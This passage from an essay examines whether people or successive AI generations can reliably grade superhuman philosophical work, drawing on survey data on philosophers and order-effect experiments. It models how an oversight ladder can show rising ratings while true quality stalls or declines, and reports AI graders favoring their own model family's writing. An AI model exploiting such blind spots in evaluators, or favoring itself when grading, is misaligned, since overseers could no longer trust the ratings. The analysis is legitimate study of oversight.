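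Adelstein's other doubt is that, at some level of ability, philosophers might no longer be able to recognize work better than their own. He would find it a bit surprising if a pattern that holds in other fields, and seems to hold in philosophy, stopped abruptly. But it could fade gradually, which would also limit the ladder.

Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought's podcast, was skeptical that recursive self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. They also discussed whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, and how selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird could lock in something mediocre. The flat-Earth exception carries the risk of lock-in. If a later system concluded that the hospital should worry more about the insects its pest controllers kill than about its pigs, a grader might take the conclusion as proof of bad reasoning. If the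 conclusion were correct, developers would be training the next generation of systems to reject it.

### Why judging might be easier than writing

Parfit is a convenient example because students have usually heard that he was a great moral philosopher before they open his books. Their admiration may therefore owe as much to his reputation as to their own judgment. They can also learn from decades of commentary which of his arguments survived criticism. The overseer of the hospital's four pages has no such reputation or commentary to rely on.

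The graders' task is also harder than recognising that Parfit is a better philosopher than they are, because they have to rank several pieces of work that are all better than anything they could write. A casual chess player knows that two grandmasters are better than she is, because either would beat her every time. But if they recommend different moves in the same position, she may have no idea which is right.

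In mathematics it is clear why judging is easier than producing. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 times 97 is 8,051. Proofs are similar, because a reader can check them one step at a time.

Good counterexamples in philosophy seem to be easier to recognise than to think of. Philosophers before Gettier mostly overlooked the problem with defining knowledge as justified true belief, yet a case that shows the problem takes a minute to follow. A woman glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and correctly concludes that it is three o'clock. She has a good reason for her belief, but few people would say that she knows the time. Most readers who accept the case would never have thought of it themselves.

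Much other philosophy has few steps that a reader can check in this way. The argument about pigs depends largely on whether its premises are plausible, and the overseer judges this with the same sense of plausibility that a writer uses to choose them. She may therefore be no better at judging premises than at choosing them.

She also has to notice what is missing. Nothing in the four pages mentions breeding children for experiments, so she had to think of that objection herself. In such cases, judging an argument requires her to produce the best objection to it. If the system is much cleverer than she is, that may be harder than writing the four pages. Other AIs could search for objections and leave her to assess them, which would help, because a good objection is usually easier to recognize than to find. But if they found none, she couldn't tell whether the argument was sound or the search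 was poor.

Some AI systems now keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they did in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, a November 2026 article for Forethought, James Tillman predicts that this will go furthest on tasks where incremental progress is easy to recognize, such as mathematics, and will spread to other subjects as AIs learn to recognize smaller differences in quality. Philosophy would be among the later subjects to benefit if small improvements in an argument are as hard to see as they appear to be.

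### How far the ladder could go

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on the graders. An AI system writes ten essays on the same question, and their true quality follows a bell curve. A judge rates all ten and picks the one she rates highest. The correlation between her ratings and true quality, r, is 1 if her ratings track quality perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it.

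The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two-thirds of the essays lie within one standard deviation of the mean.) The judge's favorite is therefore about 1.54 standard deviations above average in her ratings. But each standard deviation of rating corresponds, on average, to only r standard deviations of quality, so:

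expected gain in quality = 1.54 × r standard deviations

If r is 0.5, the gain is 0.77 standard deviations, and an essay of that quality is better than about 78 percent of what the system writes. Suppose developers then train a new system whose essays are on average as good as the chosen one and vary as much as before. The new system judges the next round.

A better philosopher is probably a better judge, which would raise r. But the essays are now better too, and the differences between them may be harder to see, which would lower r. If these effects cancel out, r stays at 0.5 and every round adds another 0.77 standard deviations. If r falls by 0.1 each round, the gains are 0.77, 0.62, 0.46, 0.31 and 0.15, about 2.3 in total, and then they stop.

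| How r changes from a start of 0.5 | Total gain in standard deviations | When the gains end |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 7.7 after ten rounds, and still growing | Never |
| Falls by 0.05 each round | 4.2 | After ten rounds |
| Falls by a fifth of its value each round | Approaches 3.8 | They shrink toward zero |
| Falls by 0.1 each round | 2.3 | After five rounds |
| Halves each round | Approaches 1.5 | They shrink toward zero |

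The total gain therefore depends on how quickly judging skill declines as the work improves. Nobody has measured this for philosophy, so nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and the rows differ widely. With a gain of 2.3 standard deviations, the final system's average essay is better than about 99 percent of the first system's essays. A perfect judge could get a slightly larger gain, about 2.5, in a single round by picking the best of 100 essays from the first system. An imperfect judge benefits less from having more essays to choose from. If r is 0.5, going from 10 essays to 100 raises the gain from 0.77 to about 1.25, and if r is 0, the extra essays add nothing.

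The judges would not see the gains stop, because their favorite in each round gets a rating about 1.54 standard deviations above average whatever r is. After five rounds, judges who took their ratings at face value would believe that the essays had improved by 7.7 standard deviations, more than three times the real improvement in the example where r falls by 0.1. If r fell below zero because the judges had come to prefer showy but worse arguments, quality would decline while the ratings kept rising.

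AI judges might also start below 0.5. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), AI ratings of poems correlated with those of two professional scholars at only about 0.3 for thematic relevance and authenticity of language. The AI judges broadly agreed with one another but shared a weakness in judging the poems' formal structure, which the paper attributes to overlapping training data. Agreement among AIs, which Adelstein would treat as a sign of truth, may have a similar cause. *CSWBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, rated creative writing from its own model family more generously than writing from others. That bias would matter if each generation of AI graded its successor.

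### Choosing a method on questions with answers

Adelstein thinks that arguably the most promising plan is one that doesn't require anyone to grade philosophy. He credits it to Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies advanced AI. Developers train several superintelligent AIs, each with its own "epistemic constitution", or set of rules for reasoning. The AIs might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, simplicity, judgments about particular cases and general principles. The developers test them on questions that people can check, in areas such as mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting. They then ask the AI that does best the questions that nobody can check, and trust its answers.

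In a 2024 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Shulman described a danger that such a plan might reduce: people could use AI to shield their political, religious or ethical convictions from criticism. He said an AI built for this would need some "doublethink", because it would have to reason about those convictions differently from how it reasons about whether code will run. Holding an AI to the same rules on every subject would guard against such special pleading, but ethics may legitimately call for different reasoning.

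Adelstein raises this objection himself. In subjects where answers can be checked, good reasoning may mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data. In ethics, a reasoner may also need the right starting intuitions, and someone who starts from the wrong ones could become more consistent without getting closer to the truth.

Suppose two AIs have the same constitution and equally good records in forecasting and mathematics. One starts from the intuition that a pig's pain matters as much as equal pain in a person, and the other that it matters a hundredth as much. They may well give the hospital opposite advice. Since neither intuition affects a forecast or a proof, no test on checkable questions could show which AI to trust. People could ask which intuition is more reasonable, but then they would be judging philosophy again.

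Adelstein replies that superintelligent AIs would presumably lack the standard biases that distort human intuitions, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because one can't picture it. This would help someone who cares too little about a million pigs only because she can't imagine a million of anything, but it would not help if unbiased reasoners could still disagree about how much one pig's pain matters.

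He also suggests combining the views of the AIs that have the best constitutions, so that the outcome doesn't depend on the quirks of one. He would use several plans together too, and argues that similar answers from very different methods would be evidence that the methods were tracking the truth. But he expects AIs to pick up many of their intuitions from human writing. The ladder and Shulman's plan would then start from much the same intuitions, and a mistake about pigs found in most human writing could remain in the results of both.

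## The profession's record of agreeing, changing its mind and spotting good work

Adelstein's ladder starts with human philosophers as the graders, and philosophers have been grading one another for centuries. If their training teaches them to tell good work from bad, the profession should show some sign of it. Philosophers might agree where the arguments are strong, change their minds when better arguments appear and notice important work quickly. This evidence is only observational, so anything unusual about philosophers may come from who joins the profession, what they learn there or what it rewards.

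### What philosophers believe

In November 2009, Bourget and Chalmers invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, to answer 30 questions, and 931 did (*What do philosophers believe?*, 2014). For each question, respondents could accept an answer, lean toward one, or give another response, such as that they were undecided or that the question was too unclear.

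Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020 with 100 questions and a wider group (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785, or 23 percent, completed it. Both surveys lean heavily toward the analytic tradition, the dominant style of philosophy in English-speaking universities.

On some questions in 2020, a large majority of respondents accepted or leaned toward one answer. About 80 percent held that the external world exists and that people can know about it. About 77 percent would refuse to enter an "experience machine" that gave them a lifetime of pleasant illusions, and 75 percent thought capital punishment impermissible. Other questions divided respondents almost evenly. Thirty-eight percent said that abstract objects such as numbers exist, and 42 percent said they do not. Between 31 and 37 percent supported each of the three main families of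 ethical theory, and some respondents endorsed more than one.

Neither survey had a question about experiments on pigs. The closest question, in 2020, was about eating animals and animal products. Of the respondents, 48 percent thought it permissible to eat both, 27 percent only the products, and 18 percent neither. A hospital that wanted to adopt the profession's view on such experiments would therefore have trouble identifying one.

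The large majorities are also weak evidence of skill. Most people who have never studied philosophy believe in the external world too. Philosophers' views on punishment may partly reflect their politics, since 53 percent favored socialism and 30 percent capitalism.

### Newcomb's problem

Of the questions that divide philosophers, Newcomb's problem matters most here because Wei Dai has used it as evidence against the profession. In the problem, a very reliable predictor offers someone a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Her choice can't change what is inside.

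If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, while people who take both receive $11,000. That difference is the argument for taking one box. Those who favor taking both argue that the money is already in place, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. The two sides disagree about whether a rational person should treat her choice as evidence of what is in the box or consider only what the choice causes.

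In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers found that 39.0 percent of respondents favored taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31.2 percent favored taking one. The other 30 percent were undecided or gave some other response. These figures leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

### Eleven years of change

To compare the two surveys fairly, Bourget and Chalmers used only the 2020 answers from 100 departments similar to those in the first survey. For each answer, they took the percentage who chose it and subtracted the average percentage for all the listed answers to that question. The answer's "swing" is how much this difference changed from 2009 to 2020.

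The largest swing was 7.5 points, away from the view that the standards for knowing something are the same in every context. The second largest was 6.7 points toward non-classical logic, which revises the standard rules of reasoning. But support for non-classical logic rose only 1.6 points, from 15.4 to 17.0 percent. Most of the swing came from a fall in support for classical logic, from 51.6 to 39.8 percent, and most of the philosophers it lost went to the "other" category. Some of them may have endorsed both kinds of logic, which the 2020 form made easier.

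Across the 29 questions in the published comparison, opinion moved toward the answer that led in 2009 on 13 and away from it on 16, though it barely moved on Newcomb's problem. If philosophers were converging, opinion should usually have moved toward the leading answer. Eleven years is short by Chalmers's own standard of convergence over a century or two, and a field could also make progress by abandoning a popular mistake. Still, these figures show no sign that the profession is settling its large questions.

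Bourget and Chalmers also looked at the people who answered both surveys. Most swings in this group were under 2 points, which they take as some support for the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. However, a swing is a net figure, so it would have been zero if 50 people had moved from one box to two and 50 others from two boxes to one. The small swings therefore rule out a general movement in one direction, but individual philosophers may have changed their minds more often than the swings indicate.

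### Specialists and everyone else

If expertise helps people find the right answer, we might expect specialists in a topic to hold different views from other philosophers, and they often do. This table uses the 2020 figures and counts only respondents who chose one of the listed answers.

| Answer | Specialty | Specialists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| God exists | Philosophy of religion | 77.8% | 17.0% |
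| Take one box in Newcomb's problem | Decision theory | 22.7% | 46.1% |
| Eating animals and animal products is permissible | Applied ethics | 40.6% | 55.1% |
| Knowledge is justified true belief | Epistemology | 20.2% | 30.4% |
| There is no philosophical knowledge | Metaphilosophy | 12.2% | 3.5% |

The figures for religion show why an outsider can't simply defer to specialists. People who study the arguments for God might come to find them convincing, but people who already believe in God may be more likely to spend a career studying them. Bourget and Chalmers note that their data can't distinguish these explanations or show whether specialists are more often right. The same doubt applies to applied ethicists, who are less likely than others to approve of eating meat, because people who already worry about animals have a reason to study animal ethics.

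Some of the specialist groups are also small. Only 48 respondents listed decision theory among their specialties, so a few people answering differently would noticeably change the figure for Newcomb's problem. Metaphilosophers, who might be recruited as overseers, were more likely than other philosophers to deny that philosophy has produced any knowledge, although nearly nine in ten of them thought it had produced at least a little.

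In the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers also found that specialists rejected the choice of answers 15.4 percent of the time, for example by accepting both or calling the question unclear, compared with 12.2 percent for non-specialists. Knowing a subject well seems to make people slightly less willing to choose between two labels, although the survey doesn't show whether they were right to object.

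### Guessing what colleagues think

Alongside the first survey, Bourget and Chalmers ran a second one asking philosophers to predict the results, a task that does have right answers. They recorded guesses from 216 members of the 99 departments, removed the "other" responses and compared the guesses with the actual percentages.

The average guess was wrong by 14.8 percentage points. On a question with two answers, this is like expecting an even split when the true split is 65 to 35. The errors often pointed the same way, so they didn't cancel out. For instance, philosophers expected their colleagues to divide evenly over whether some statements are true purely because of their meanings, as "all bachelors are unmarried" seems to be. In fact, 71 percent thought that there are such statements. As a group, the guessers picked the wrong leading answer on four of the 30 questions. One of these was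 about ethical theory, where they expected consequentialism to lead and deontology did. (Consequentialists judge acts by their results, while deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results.)

The philosophers' guesses were better on Newcomb's problem. Their average guess was that 60.0 percent of those who chose a side would take two boxes, and the true figure was 59.6 percent. Individual guesses were still off by 15.7 points on average, but here the high and low guesses balanced out. The philosophers slightly underestimated how popular their own views were.

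Someone could be bad at predicting philosophers' opinions and still be excellent at judging their arguments. But errors in prediction affect how philosophers treat each other's work. Bourget and Chalmers suggest that a view becomes received wisdom when most people believe that most people hold it. Authors who reject that view then have to argue at length for a claim that a majority may already accept. If a philosopher tells the hospital's overseer that nobody takes a premise in the four pages seriously anymore, she should ask how he knows.

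### Progress that philosophers recognized

In some cases, most philosophers came to agree that they had learned something. The standard example is Gettier's refutation of the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Within a few years of his three-page article, philosophers were trying to repair the definition or replace it.

Even this agreement is less complete than its reputation suggests. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, 23.6 percent of respondents still accepted or leaned toward the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, 32.2 percent favored a different analysis, and 30.6 percent thought that no analysis was possible. Some of the first group may have meant that the old definition works if "justified" is read strictly enough, a view compatible with learning from Gettier. Others may reject his verdict about the cases.

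The verification principle is a second example. In the 1920s and 1930s, the logical positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true or false by definition or if observation could bear on it. They hoped to use this principle to dismiss much of traditional metaphysics as nonsense. In 1936 the British philosopher A. J. Ayer offered a precise version, which said that a factual statement is meaningful if, together with some other premises, it implies an observation that those premises do not imply alone.

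Every statement passes this test. Ayer wanted to exclude the statement "the Absolute is lazy", for example, but it passes if we add the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this paper is white". Together they imply that this paper is white, which the added premise alone does not. The same method works for any other statement. Ayer published a repair in 1946, but three years later the logician Alonzo Church showed that almost any statement still passed. Critics also asked whether the principle could pass its own test, since it seems to be neither a definition nor something that observation could support. In the 1970s Ayer said on television that nearly all of logical positivism had been false.

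In both cases, philosophers agreed that something was wrong with a theory, and the reason was short enough for anyone to check. A person could follow Church's proof without any opinion about metaphysics. Philosophers have not reached similar agreement on what knowledge or meaning is. This record suggests that they can recognize a decisive refutation, including one they failed to think of themselves. It is weaker evidence that they can recognize a correct theory.

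The reception of logical positivism also counts against the profession's judgment. Many able philosophers admired the verification principle for years, although the objection to Ayer's version takes only a few lines to state.

### Work that philosophers missed

In 1879 the German logician Gottlob Frege published the *Begriffsschrift*, a short book that introduced a new system of logic. Its main advance was a way to handle "every" and "some" in the same sentence. Logicians could now distinguish "everyone loves someone", where each person may love somebody different, from "there is someone whom everyone loves". George Boole's algebra, the leading system of the time, had no good way to do this.

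Two of the best-qualified judges in Europe reviewed the book and failed to see its importance. John Venn, who devised the Venn diagram, wrote in the journal *Mind* that Frege's system could not compare with Boole's. Ernst Schröder, a German authority on Boole's algebra, thought Frege had mostly repeated Boole's work in a clumsier notation. Frege's ideas later became the basis of modern logic. In the 2020 survey, 95 respondents named him as a philosopher whose approach they shared, the seventh-highest total.

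Venn and Schröder were experts in logic, which is about as checkable as philosophy gets, but they found the new system awkward compared with the one they knew. Specialists could make the same mistake with a strange but important piece of AI philosophy, particularly if its value only becomes clear after other people have built on it.

Philosophers know about Frege's case because the profession eventually corrected itself. If it has permanently overlooked equally good work, nobody can list that work. The known cases therefore show that good judges sometimes fail, but not how often.

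Journals may also keep out whole styles of philosophy. In *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*, Katzav and Vaesen (2017) examine changes in editorial policy at *Mind* under G. E. Moore and Gilbert Ryle, and argue that peer review favored some philosophical approaches over others. If so, some papers had little chance of publication however good they were by the standards of their own tradition. But a defender of Moore or Ryle could reply that the disfavored approaches were worse, and deciding who was right would take philosophical judgment.

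### Whether referees agree

Journal referees do roughly what an overseer does. They read an unfamiliar argument and recommend accepting it, rejecting it or sending it back for revision. If philosophers share a standard of quality, two referees should agree about the same paper more often than chance. No established figure exists for how often they agree, but individual journals have some relevant records. Daily Nous, a news site for the profession, has presented one journal's data on whether "Reviewer 2" deserves a terrible reputation.

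The number would need careful handling. Suppose two referees each recommend rejecting 90 percent of papers and choose them at random. They will agree 82 percent of the time, almost always on rejection. Statisticians therefore use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here 82 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0. If the referees agreed on 91 percent of papers, kappa would be 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

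Journals also don't always collect two opinions on a paper. Under the *Peer Review Policy* of the philosophy journal Ergo, an area editor decides on each paper and consults outside reviewers only when appropriate. A measure of agreement based only on papers with two reports could leave out many of the weak ones, on which referees might have agreed most easily.

Other fields give little reason to expect a high figure. Rothwell and Martyn reported in 2000 that referees in clinical neuroscience agreed little or no more than chance would predict. Low agreement doesn't necessarily make refereeing useless. According to Aarhus University's *New article by Brad Wray* (2025), Wray argues that critics of scientific peer review have overemphasized agreement between referees. An editor might choose one referee who knows the literature and another who can check a formal proof, and both could be right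 about different parts of the paper. But an overseer who has only two conflicting verdicts on the hospital's four pages still has to decide between them.

### The charge that philosophers underestimate the difficulty

In an online discussion with several academic philosophers, Wei Dai said he was increasingly worried that their profession underestimates how hard philosophy is. He offered six observations:

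- Philosophers express little interest in metaphilosophy.
- They express little interest in whether AIs will be good at philosophy.
- Few of them worry that philosophical difficulties could obstruct the alignment of AI with human values, or make AI more dangerous.
- They propose new solutions with great confidence, even to very old questions and even after failing to convince many colleagues.
- They rarely make a sustained attack on their own ideas or change their minds because of other people's arguments.
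- They rarely argue that the right response to a question is uncertainty or confusion, although some do so in ethics.

Dai suggested three explanations. People in general are overconfident, people who appreciate how hard philosophy is may avoid it as a career, and academic culture doesn't reward modesty or admitting confusion. A commenter proposed a fourth, that philosophers often take positions to signal which group they belong to. Dai thought this might be true of political philosophy and the philosophy of religion but not of more technical topics, where it is hard to see what group a position would signal.

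Simon Goldstein, an academic philosopher who works on AI safety, thought most of his colleagues take the difficulty quite seriously. He described metaphilosophy as a flourishing subfield and pointed to a growing group of philosophers who work on AI safety. Many of those he knows would welcome a pause in AI development, partly because they think alignment is very hard. He also thought the confident tone of philosophy papers was mostly a stylistic convention and didn't show how sure their authors were.

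The 2009 survey partly tests this last reply, because respondents could choose between accepting a view and leaning toward it without having to write in the style of a journal article. Bourget and Chalmers found that 32 percent of all respondents accepted one of the two answers to Newcomb's problem outright and 20 percent only leaned toward one. On ethical theory, 25 percent accepted one of the three main theories and 43 percent leaned toward one. Philosophers are evidently more tentative about ethics, which fits Dai's exception. On Newcomb's problem, most of those who took a side accepted it outright, despite knowing that many of their colleagues disagreed.

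In 2020, 78 of the 1,785 respondents (about 4 percent) listed metaphilosophy as a specialty. Dai would probably not count all of them. He told Goldstein that by metaphilosophy he meant an attempt to understand all philosophical reasoning in a unified way, including the reasoning in metaphilosophy itself.

A second academic philosopher in the discussion said that many colleagues become more interested in method as they gain experience, partly because they notice deep disagreements about the quality of different kinds of work. The philosopher meant this as a defense, but it also suggests that philosophers don't fully share a standard for good work.

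The two philosophers disagreed about how often people in the field change their minds. Goldstein thought few of his friends had abandoned a research project because they decided it was the wrong approach, though he had left one himself after losing confidence in its advantages. The other philosopher thought that people often give up when problems accumulate, and that outsiders don't see it because nobody wants to publish a paper that only retracts an earlier one.

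This philosopher also gave two public examples. Hilary Putnam, one of the most influential philosophers of the late twentieth century, was famous for changing his mind about scientific realism and other basic questions. Wesley Salmon had argued that a real causal process can carry a mark. For example, a red filter in front of a spotlight makes the beam red all the way to the wall, but if someone colors the moving spot at one point on the wall, the color doesn't travel with it. Salmon gave up this account after Philip Kitcher produced counterexamples. These cases show that eminent philosophers can respond to arguments, but Putnam's reputation for changing his mind suggests that his behavior was unusual.

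### What two-boxing proves

In a comment on his own *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai wrote that people do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognize good philosophy. As evidence he cited the popularity of two-boxing among professional philosophers.

This argument works only if taking one box is correct, which is the question in dispute. A two-boxer could conclude from the same survey that philosophers are fairly good judges and that decision theorists, 77 percent of whom take both boxes, are the best. Someone undecided about Newcomb's problem can't use the result to judge anyone's competence. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks why academic decision theorists disagree so much with the forum's members, some of whom defend a newer theory that recommends one box. Each group can regard the other as evidence that smart people fail to recognize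 good philosophy.

Dai's argument can be made without assuming which answer to Newcomb's problem is right. Among the philosophers who picked a side in 2020, about 56 percent chose two boxes and 44 percent chose one. If the problem has only one right answer, at least 44 percent of them are mistaken.

The same reasoning applies to the whole 2009 survey. Philosophers who chose one of the listed answers were right at most about 65 percent of the time, averaged across the 30 questions, and that figure assumes the most popular answer was always correct. Many respondents were only leaning towards an answer, and some of the questions may have no single right answer. But unless such questions are common, a philosopher's considered opinion on a major question is quite likely to be wrong.

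### From the profession to one philosopher

Those figures describe a group, but the hospital has to choose one person. An average of 65 percent could mean that every philosopher is right 65 percent of the time, or that a fifth of them are always right and the rest are right 56 percent of the time. In the second case, some philosophers are superb judges, but the hospital couldn't tell from the survey which ones they are.

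A wrong conclusion also doesn't prove that someone is bad at evaluating arguments. A two-boxer may see exactly where a one-boxer's paper goes wrong and still admire how it handles an objection. Neither survey asked anyone to assess a piece of reasoning. Referees' reports would be closer to what an overseer does, but most are confidential.

The profession's faults may not be faults of its individual members. If journals prefer bold papers, a careful philosopher who wants a job will write boldly, and her published work will hide how cautious her judgment is. Members may also lack the skill that the profession's successes suggest. One person thought of Gettier's cases, and the rest of the profession could share in the progress by following a simple story. A philosopher who accepts the result today has shown only that she can recognize a refutation her teachers have already explained to her.

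One result from the 2020 survey bears on how steady philosophers' judgments are, whichever answers are right. Bourget and Chalmers asked two questions about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one, a person can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Among philosophers who chose a side on diverting the trolley, 89 percent favored it when the questions came in one order and 78 percent when they came in the other. The order is irrelevant to what anyone ought to do, yet some of these philosophers' verdicts must have depended on it. However, Bourget and Chalmers found no clear order effect in nine other pairs of related questions, so they suspect that the trolley cases are unusual.

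## Studies of whether philosophical training improves judgement

The order effect in the 2020 survey matches what experimenters had already found when they tested philosophers' verdicts directly. Since the early 2000s, experimental philosophers, who study philosophical questions with surveys and experiments, had reported that people's verdicts on imaginary cases depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as how a case is worded. This is a problem for philosophy because philosophers use such verdicts as evidence, as the overseer did when she rejected the pig argument on the ground that breeding children for experiments would obviously wrong them.

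Most people in the early studies had never studied philosophy. Philosophers who wanted to keep using imaginary cases cited this in a reply called the expertise defense, which holds that philosophers' judgments about cases don't show the biases found in untrained people. Its defenders compared philosophy to law and mathematics, where training plainly improves judgment. Timothy Williamson argued in 2011 that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks philosophy is an exception.

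Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues argued in 2010 that philosophical training is not the kind that produces reliable intuitions. A chess player who misjudges a position loses the game and can learn from it, but philosophers get no such feedback on their verdicts.

The defense makes two testable claims. According to Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral Intuitions*, it requires philosophers' intuitions to differ from other people's and to be less susceptible to irrelevant factors. If both claims are true, the hospital has a reason to trust a philosopher's judgement of the four pages' premises over a layperson's.

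### An order-effect experiment, step by step

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with academics in other fields and with people outside universities. Participants judged trolley problems, pairs of cases that differed only in luck (such as two drunk drivers, only one of whom kills somebody), and pairs that contrasted doing harm with allowing it. The order in which the cases appeared affected all three groups' judgements to a similar degree.

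The same two researchers then tried to eliminate the effect. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

The trolley part of this experiment uses cases much like the two in the 2020 survey, with a runaway boxcar in place of the trolley. Each participant sees two cases, on separate screens. In the Switch case, someone can save five people by diverting the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. The other case is either Push, in which the person saves the five by shoving a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which the person uses a lever to open a trapdoor under the victim. A random half of the participants see the Switch case first, and the rest see it second. They rate the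 action in each case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

To find the order effect, the researchers compare ratings of the same case from people who saw it in different positions. These are the averages for philosophers and non-philosophers together:

| Case | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
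| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

People who had read nothing else thought diverting the boxcar was mildly good, but people who had just considered pushing or dropping a man to his death thought it was slightly bad, even though the text of the case was identical.

The researchers also counted how many people gave both cases the same rating, since many philosophers think the two differ morally. Among participants who saw Switch and Push, 24 percent rated them equally if Switch came first and 45 percent if Push came first. The order was assigned at random, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike. The difference of 21 percentage points means that the order determined whether at least about a fifth of participants rated the cases equally. The true share could be larger, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46 percent if Switch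 came first and 70 percent if Drop came first.

The researchers used odds ratios to compare philosophers with everyone else. When Switch came first, the odds of equal ratings for Switch and Push were 24 to 76, or 0.32. When Switch came second, they were 45 to 55, or 0.82. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.39, and a ratio of 1 would mean order made no difference. If training protects people from order effects, the ratio for philosophers should be closer to 1 than the ratio for others.

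Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no statistically significant difference between the groups on either measure. For equal ratings, however, they report a trend toward a smaller order effect in philosophers (p = 0.08, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 percent of the time). Their separate figures for ethicists and other philosophers suggest that philosophers' answers shifted by roughly 14 points, compared with a little over 20 in the whole sample. Training may therefore have helped somewhat on this measure, though order still affected philosophers' answers substantially.

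### Looking for philosophers who are immune

The 2015 experiment also tested whether reflection would reduce the order effect. Half of the participants received instructions to reflect, consider arguments on both sides and imagine different versions of each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The median time spent on the first trolley case rose from 49 to 98 seconds, but the order effect was no smaller.

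The order effect was no smaller among philosophers who already knew the trolley problem (77 percent), those who said they had held a stable opinion about it (40 percent), or those who claimed expertise on the issue (20 percent). Among professors who specialized in ethics, the share giving equal ratings rose from 26 percent when Switch came first to 56 percent when it came second. For the other philosophers, it rose from 42 to 52 percent. This difference is weak evidence that studying ethics makes people more suggestible, because the comparison included only 99 specialists, and a researcher who compares many subgroups will find some large differences by chance.

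Schwitzgebel and Cushman say the result surprised them. They still doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on trolley problems, would have changed her verdict depending on the order of the cases. But they write that they have not yet found evidence of a level of expertise that protects people from order effects.

The philosopher Regina Rini found the earlier result puzzling for a different reason. Experts shouldn't need a fresh intuition about a case they have taught for years. Peter Singer, for example, has argued for decades that failing to give to the distant poor is like leaving a child to drown, so he can answer a question about it from memory. Rini suggested the order effect might come from philosophers who had never settled on a view of trolley cases. In that case, the effect would threaten philosophy only if those philosophers relied on trolley intuitions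 in their work.

The 2015 questions about stable opinions were partly a response to an early version of Rini's paper. She was not fully satisfied with them, since few professionals like to describe their opinions as unstable. She wanted experimenters to test philosophers who rely on particular intuitions in print and believe those intuitions are reliable. That would be a fairer test of the expertise defense, but its results would matter less to a hospital, which will have to hire someone who has published nothing on most of the questions the AI system raises.

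An order effect also doesn't show how many individuals are unreliable. Most of the philosophers may have given answers that didn't depend on the order. But even a modest rate of instability can be a serious problem in a long argument. If the argument rests on five verdicts, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of depending on something arbitrary, the chance that all five are stable is about 33 percent.

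### From verdicts to principles

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood suggested that participants may learn something from the first case. Someone who has just thought about pushing the hiker may notice that flipping a switch also kills a person who was in no danger. It would then be reasonable to judge the switch case differently than if it had come first. Schwitzgebel thinks trained philosophers were unlikely to learn anything new about trolleys during a short questionnaire.

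One question avoids the problem because participants answered it after seeing all the cases. It concerned the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Pushing the hiker uses his body to stop the boxcar, while the death on the sidetrack is a side effect. In the 2012 experiment, 62 percent of the philosophers who saw a Switch-type case before a Push-type case went on to endorse the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who saw the cases in the opposite order.

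This seems to happen because philosophers like their principles to fit their verdicts. Of those who saw the Push-type case first, 73 percent rated the two cases equally, compared with 54 percent of those who saw it second. Philosophers who rated the cases equally then had less reason to accept a principle that distinguishes them. Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophers' skill in such cases may lie more in finding principles to justify verdicts they have already reached than in applying principles consistently.

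That would be worrying for the hospital. A layperson who reacted arbitrarily to the four pages might not generalise from that reaction, but a philosopher might turn it into a general rule about what people owe to the animals they create. The rule could then govern experiments that nobody had in mind.

However, the second experiment did not replicate the finding about the doctrine. In 2015, 59 percent of philosophers endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 62 percent after seeing it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that only 66 philosophers saw conditions close to the original ones, too few to confirm or rule out the earlier difference. They did find that 32 percent of philosophers who had read the trapdoor case said it is better to harm someone face to face than impersonally, compared with 22 percent of those who had read the pushing case. Non-philosophers showed no detectable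 shift. The evidence that arbitrary factors influence philosophers' principles is therefore mixed, and much weaker than the evidence that such factors influence their verdicts on cases.

### Saving, killing and the choice of words

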